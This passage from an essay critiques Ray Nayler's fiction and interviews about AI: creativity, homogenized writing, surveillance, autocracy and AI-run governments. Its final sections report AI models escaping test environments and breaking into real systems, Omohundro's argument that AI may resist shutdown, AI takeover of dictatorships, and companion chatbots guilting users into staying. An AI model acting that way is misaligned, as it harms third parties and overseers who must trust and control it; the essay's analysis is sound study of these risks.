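Nayler could object that such results recombine known techniques, but most human proofs do too. He has described his own novels in similar terms, telling Blue Labyrinths that anyone who knew his reading would see that a book of his is "basically made out of these hundred books". If his novels still count as something new, a machine's results should too.

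The essay is wrong that predicting likely words must produce average work. What is likely depends on what came before. After a page of a strong chess player's moves, the likeliest next move is a strong one. After "2,417 × 389 =", the likeliest continuation is 940,213, even if nobody has ever written that calculation down, and a program can't reliably get such calculations right without doing something equivalent to the arithmetic. A series of likely words can also form a very unlikely passage. If each word of a 200-word passage had a one-in-two chance of being chosen, the chance of that exact passage would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

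After training language models to predict text, developers train them further by rewarding answers that pass a check and letting them try many approaches and keep what works. DeepMind's AlphaGo, an older program, shows what this can do. It first learned to predict human moves in the board game Go, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016, seven years before Nayler's essay, it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it calculated a human would choose about one time in ten thousand. Some commentators took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

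Unpredictability alone doesn't make something creative. The least predictable next word in almost any sentence is nonsense, and a user can get a language model to produce plenty of it by raising a setting called temperature. The hard part is finding an unlikely word that fits. Mathematicians can check whether a surprising step works, but there is no comparable test for a novel, so the proofs don't show that AI can write a great one. They do refute Nayler's claim that everything these models produce would be a sequel to what came before.

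The evidence on fiction is less clear. In a 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers and AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors in short passages, and 159 readers compared the results without knowing who or what had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI versions after the team trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. The study tested imitation, which Nayler had already conceded AI could do, at least crudely. But he also said the product would be no more than serviceable, and the experts' preference is hard to reconcile with that.

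### More of the same

The evidence better supports his point about sameness. In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University had 118 people, about half in India and half in the United States, write short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI that suggested the next few words. The AI tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. The Indian writers kept 25% of the suggestions and the Americans 19%. With the AI, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans' in both style and content. The Indians also saved less time per suggestion, because they had to correct more of them.

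That was a short experiment with autocomplete, so its results may not apply to a novelist who asks a chatbot to criticise a draft. But models are also repetitive when they write without a human. In another 2025 study, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver.

An earlier experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024 suggests why people might not notice. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas more novel on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. Nobody reading just one of them could have detected this loss of variety, which is close to Nayler's point that an absence of choice is hard to sense.

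All of this could happen even if a model can make something new. If millions of people ask the same few systems similar questions, they will get similar answers. Developers add to the effect when they train chatbots to give the kind of answer that most raters like.

### Buyers who accept less

The argument about buyers doesn't depend on the premise about innovation either. A company that can sell adequate stories has little reason to pay for original ones, whether or not its software could write them. Nayler's example of stale storytelling, *The Avengers* again and again, was made by people.

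His history is shakier. He presents Ford's five-dollar day of 1914 as a promise of better work that turned out to mean monotony, but the moving assembly line came first, in 1913, and Ford roughly doubled pay partly because so many workers were quitting. The buyers didn't stay complacent for long. The price of a Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the 1920s, which let many people own a car for the first time, but so many then switched to General Motors' more comfortable and colourful cars that Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927. Nayler could still cite General Motors as support, since its yearly model changes encouraged people to replace cars that still ran well.

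The tomato is a better example. Breeders wanted fruit that ripened evenly, and in 2012 Ann Powell and colleagues showed that the mutation behind even ripening also reduces the fruit's sugar. Nobody set out to make tomatoes bland, but growers weren't paid for flavour. However, shoppers have complained about supermarket tomatoes for decades, so a poor product doesn't necessarily destroy people's taste for a good one.

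Nayler also says the issue isn't economic, because companies spend very little on writers compared with their other costs. That makes it harder to see why companies would replace writers. He would have done better to say that even poorly paid writers cost far more per page than a program, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants filler in bulk.

Nayler tried to reassure artists by telling them that AI could flood the market with mediocre work but never match their inventiveness. If AI can match it, artists will lose the most, because they will have to compete with it on originality as well as price, and the companies he describes will have even less reason to hire them.

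## What does he fear people will do with AI?

In *The Mountain in the Sea*, a company uses AI to profit from slave labor. One subplot follows Eiko, a young man whom kidnappers sold into the crew of the *Sea Wolf*, a fishing ship with an AI captain. The AI decides where the ship goes and how long it stays out, to make as much profit as possible from a sea with few fish left. Enslaved people haul in and process the catch under armed guard.

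The slavery Nayler describes has a real precedent. In 2015 Associated Press reporters traced seafood on sale in the United States to enslaved crews in Indonesia, and their work helped free more than 2,000 men. Those ships had human captains. With a program in charge, the crew are still kidnapped and guarded, but there is nobody on the bridge whom they could shame, bribe or take to court. The owners can also profit from slavery without giving the slaves any orders themselves.

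DIANIMA, the company that built Evrim and emptied the Con Dao islands of their residents, is harder to condemn because its armed drones keep fishing fleets away from the octopuses. But it protects the animals in the hope of profiting from understanding their minds, so their safety depends on the company staying interested in them.

The novel's AI companions do subtler harm. People call them "point-fives" because they offer about half of a relationship. They listen and answer but never need anything. Ha confides in one named Kamran. The danger is that people who get used to such company will lose patience with human beings.

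Real companion apps are more demanding than the companions Nayler imagined. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. More than a third of the time, the chatbot tried to keep them talking, for instance by making them feel guilty about leaving. Companies that earn money from attention have a reason to build companions that demand more of it. That incentive supports Nayler's habit of looking at who owns the machine, even though he got this detail wrong.

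He also imagines AI that helps people while the economy around them stays cruel. In his 2024 story "A Gray Magic", as Strange Horizons describes it, a young woman is dying in a world that consists almost entirely of shift work. Her hospice care is a chatbot, which encourages her to make the most of her remaining time.

### Companies that act alive

When Liptak remarked that the corporation in the octopus novel seems to gain a mind of its own, Nayler answered that bureaucracies have an "autopoietic" urge to keep themselves going. The term comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela and describes a system that continually makes and repairs itself, as a cell does. Nayler said that big systems in the novel imitate minds and life, sometimes in "really pernicious ways".

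This can happen without the organisation itself wanting anything. Its staff want to keep their jobs, and organisations that can't cover their costs close, so those that remain tend to be good at surviving. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio. Three years after a vaccine arrived in 1955, it took up birth defects instead of closing.

But some companies try to end their own independence. In 2022 Twitter's directors sued Elon Musk to make him complete his purchase of the company, because the price was good for shareholders. What a corporation does depends on its managers' incentives, which most often favor its survival. This is more hopeful than Nayler's comparison with living things, because a legislature can change a manager's incentives more easily than an animal's instincts.

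### Two ways to stop arguing

In *Where the Axe Is Buried*, Nayler moves from companies to governments. The Federation, a thinly disguised Russia, has had the same president for longer than a human lifetime, because doctors move his mind into a new body whenever the old one wears out. Officially, each body is a new man. The novelist Cory Doctorow (2025) explains in his review that the state invents a family, friends and teachers for him, and people pretend to believe it. Nayler told Cosmic Log that the president even stages coups against his own government, so that he can blame it for past mistakes and promise to fix them. At his latest transfer, he had his brain sped up to three times its normal rate. According to The Quill to Live's *Where The Axe Is Buried* (2025), this mostly annoys him, because his briefers still talk at normal speed.

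Most of western Europe has instead given the hard decisions to AI "prime ministers", or PMs, which supporters call rationalization. A PM works out what people need and where those needs conflict, then proposes policies that a tame parliament approves. In a passage that a reader copied onto the Goodreads page for the French edition, *Où repose la hache*, a character called George defends the system. He says that when Greece rationalized, there were riots and people died, and the politicians came within one vote of switching the PM off, but the PM found a way out of debt that no human had seen.

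Nayler's PMs have reduced extreme poverty and carbon emissions, and they don't take bribes or run for re-election. SFcrowsnest's *Where The Axe Is Buried by Ray Naylor* describes how officials carry out even the PMs' strangest decisions, because the PMs have always turned out to be right in the end. After enough successes, officials can't tell a bad order from a brilliant one that nobody understands yet.

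People in the rationalized countries are also less free than they think. Palmer, the London boyfriend of a Federation scientist named Lilia, works in a warehouse where computers direct his every movement, as SciFi Mind's *Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler* points out. Doctorow mentions a character from the Federation who finds London's cameras a strange relief because they are there to sell her things, not to punish her.

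Speculiction's *Review of Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler* (2025) calls it implausible that people would accept AI leaders so easily. Opinion polls make it less far-fetched. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm, although 69% of Britons were against it. But people who tell a pollster they are fed up with politicians might not obey a machine that doubles their heating bill, so the reviewer still has a point about how quickly the change happens.

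### Tracking people by their choices

In the Federation, a person's social credit score sets how far from home they may go. Lilia has come back to see her sick father. One day she returns from the shops to find that her permitted circle no longer includes a food store. Later her father's score falls to zero and his door locks him in.

China has no single score of this kind for every citizen, but officials there have used Covid health codes in a similar way. In June 2022, more than 1,300 people wanted to protest about frozen savings at banks in Henan province. To keep them at home, local officials turned their health codes red, which barred them from public transport even though they weren't ill. The officials were disciplined after a public outcry.

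Hiding your face doesn't help much in the novel because of a technique called "choiceprint", which searches surveillance data for a person's routines. Someone in a mask who buys their usual energy drink at the usual sort of shop may give themselves away. Researchers can already do something close to this. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people, with the names removed. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people. Recognising a fugitive who has moved to a new city would be harder, but people find it difficult to change their habits.

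Lilia's invention maps the connections in a person's brain from a distance and displays the person's state of mind as a shifting, dreamlike scene in a box, which she calls a diorama. She left two with Palmer, one showing his mind and one showing hers. The device can also change people's minds, so that they make a choice someone else planted and believe it was their own.

Nayler told Cosmic Log that split-brain experiments inspired this. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the speaking half of one such patient's brain and a snowy scene to the other half. When they asked him to pick matching pictures, he chose a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The speaking half hadn't seen the snow, but he explained without hesitation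 that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. People with intact brains also make up reasons for their choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

These experiments are good evidence that people invent explanations, but not that anyone can plant a particular decision. The science behind the device is much weaker. Brian Clegg, in Popular Science Books' *Where the Axe is Buried* (2025), rightly objects that it relies on quantum entanglement, which couldn't work that way. Measurements on two entangled particles agree in surprising ways, but nobody can use them on their own to send a message, let alone to read or steer a brain. Even the best real mind reading is far more limited. A decoder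 that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues built in 2023 could recover the gist of a story someone was hearing, but only after about 16 hours in a brain scanner, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something else.

### When the prime ministers fail

Nurlan, a minor parliamentary official in a small republic, is stuck inside a government building while a crowd tries to break in. The republic's new PM keeps doubling energy prices, and George thinks it is "doing what it is designed to do". Nurlan believes he is fighting for freedom by following texted instructions from Hazal, a girlfriend he has never met and who isn't human. Fantasy Literature's *Where the Axe is Buried by Ray Nayler* notes that his actions aren't what he thinks they are and that they lead to a devastating change in the PMs, and one country after another falls apart.

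Readers disagree about who is responsible. Doctorow writes that the PMs start to sabotage their own states, while Notes from the Neogene's *The Professional Novel* describes a conspiracy that undermines them. One Goodreads reviewer wondered whether an AI tasked with improving society might end itself to do so, and called the idea wishful thinking. Another character admits that officials "mystified the public" by presenting the PMs as intelligent, when they were only advanced statistical calculators. Nayler wrote something similar about ChatGPT in *TIME*, though the novel's calculators can bring down a continent.

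The Federation falls too. Conspirators set out to put the mind of Zoya, an exiled dissident, into the body meant for the president. In her banned book, *The Forever Argument*, Zoya argues that no technology or leader can end disagreement, and that people need opposition to stay human. After the collapse, survivors form small communities, and one character speaks of "a thousand different ways of living together being tried out".

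Grossberg, in *Ray Nayler’s Where the Axe is Buried offers realistic cautionary tale*, points out that the political culture that produced the Federation outlives it, so the ending isn't a simple victory. Reading Reality's *A- #BookReview* (2025) expects things to improve for a while and then go wrong again because of human nature. The harm caused by the collapse gets much less attention. futureboy, in *Where the Axe is Buried by Ray Nayler*, complains that Nayler covers in a few pages what has filled several seasons of more than one television drama. A sudden failure of the systems that run energy and transport would kill people who depend on hospitals and medicines, and few of them would survive to try a new way of living.

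The way the two systems fall also fits badly with Zoya's book. Reading Reality finds one person secretly directing everything without the other characters' knowledge. If people need open argument, it's odd that a few insiders free them through a secret plot that nobody votes on. Nayler may have meant this as a warning. He told Cosmic Log he hoped readers would finish the book asking "What do I do?" rather than looking for his answer.

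Many reviewers liked the ideas better than the thriller. Clegg thought the novel "entirely fails to thrill" and found the extracts from Zoya's world-changing book wishy-washy. Publishers Weekly, in its review *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2024), admired the writing but had trouble keeping track of at least six narrators. But The Irish Times, in *The best new sci-fi/fantasy books*, thought the book worked both as a thriller and as a novel of ideas, and Big Issue, in *Where the Axe is Buried by Ray Nayler review*, called it "first-rate writing in any genre". The novel was one of 14 nominees for the Prometheus Award for Best Novel, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to fiction about freedom.

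Grossberg, who founded the society, says that Nayler shows no sign of having read the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. A PM with enough surveillance might overcome this problem. Zoya's objection would still stand, because people want different things and more data can't settle whose wishes should take priority.

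### What he has seen autocrats do

Nayler's worries about surveillance come partly from experience. He told Cosmic Log that he had spent a total of more than a decade in authoritarian states. He says autocrats now learn from one another faster and sell one another tools to spy on their citizens, so they survive protests that would once have brought them down. He also thinks AI helps the powerful push other people towards choices that suit the powerful.

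Research supports much of this. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that protests then became less likely. Barez, Friend and colleagues also conclude in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) that such systems strengthen authoritarian power. But companies in democracies sell surveillance technology too. In a 2019 survey, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese companies were supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies were supplying it to 32. About half of advanced democracies were using it.

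Nayler is less consistent about whether such regimes can last. He told Cosmic Log that rulers who are completely ruthless "can never lose power". Two months later, in Writer's Voice's *AI, Autocracy, and Afterlife* (2025), he said that dissatisfaction "will always eventually undermine autocracy". Both claims are too strong. Bashar al-Assad killed enormous numbers of Syrians and still lost power in December 2024. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948, and even if it eventually falls, people have already lived and died under its rule.

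As a remedy, Nayler likes data sovereignty, which he found in Jer Thorp's book *Living in Data*. He describes it as the idea that the use of data should have rules, and that data about a community has to benefit that community. This would rule out a good deal of what happens in his novel. But it is hard to decide who speaks for a community, and data sovereignty protects people only if they can overrule whoever claims to represent them. Governments use the same phrase when they demand that companies keep citizens' data inside the country, as Russia has done since 2015, and that makes the data easier for the security services to reach.

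### A minister without a pulse

In September 2025, five months after the novel came out, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet. He said it would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website. It now had a woman's face and voice and wore traditional Albanian dress, and within a week it addressed parliament in a video.

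Diella has far less power than a PM, and a presidential decree made Rama responsible for it. But it is promoted with the same claim, that a machine can't favour relatives or take bribes. The people who run it can do both. In December 2025 the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella were placed under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of tenders. The suspicions are unproven, and nobody has said that Diella itself rigged anything, but the case illustrates Nayler's point that a government's machine is only as neutral as the people who run it.

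AI companies have begun to argue about the larger version of this question. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he wants to surrender human free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

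That distinction is useful, but cars are an awkward example for a reader of Nayler. Notes from the Neogene highlights a scene after the collapse in which an old man drives for the first time in years. Driving had become illegal once machines did it better, and he says "They took that from us". People in that world lost the freedom to drive without having to vote for AI government. Setting energy prices also looks like a task, but those prices can lead a crowd to try to break into parliament.

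### Whether the machine itself can be the danger

Cosmic Log reports that Nayler doesn't expect AI agents to turn into evil overlords, but doesn't give his reasons. His other interviews suggest one. He believes that only living things act for the sake of a future state, and a program has no body to feed or death to avoid, so it would have no reason of its own to seize power. The line "The machine was nothing but a tool" in the novel fits this view.

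His own account of corporations counts against that argument. If an organisation can fight for its survival without being alive, a program might too. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how. Even without fearing death or wanting power, a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, because it can't finish the job otherwise.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari says in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) that fascism isn't the worst case, because "Fascism is still human". In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI could take over a dictatorship much more easily than a democracy. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts and the state governors, but in a dictatorship it might need to control only one man. The conspirators in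 Nayler's plot exploit the same weakness, since they can bring down the Federation by changing what is in the president's head. But the protection Harari describes depends on institutions that are willing to say no, and the parliaments in Nayler's West no longer do.

There is now evidence that AI systems can do harm nobody asked for. Finn (2026) writes in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told its Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted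 evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued the task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

Nayler could fairly reply that a company set up the tests, made the mistake and stood to gain from the product. None of the four cases looks like a bid for power. But unlike a hammer, a model can discount evidence, and a careful human tester who saw signs of a real company's network would have stopped. Better laws and more honest owners would make such mistakes rarer, but changing how a model behaves after someone makes one takes better training and testing.

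Nayler's fiction allows for AI turning on the people who deploy it more than his doubts about AI overlords suggest. The *Sea Wolf* does what its owners want, at the crew's expense, but in Doctorow's reading of the book, the PMs turn on the states that installed them. George, who defends the system, can't tell a PM that has gone wrong from one that is following its instructions, and by the time anyone could be sure, the crowd is already at the door.
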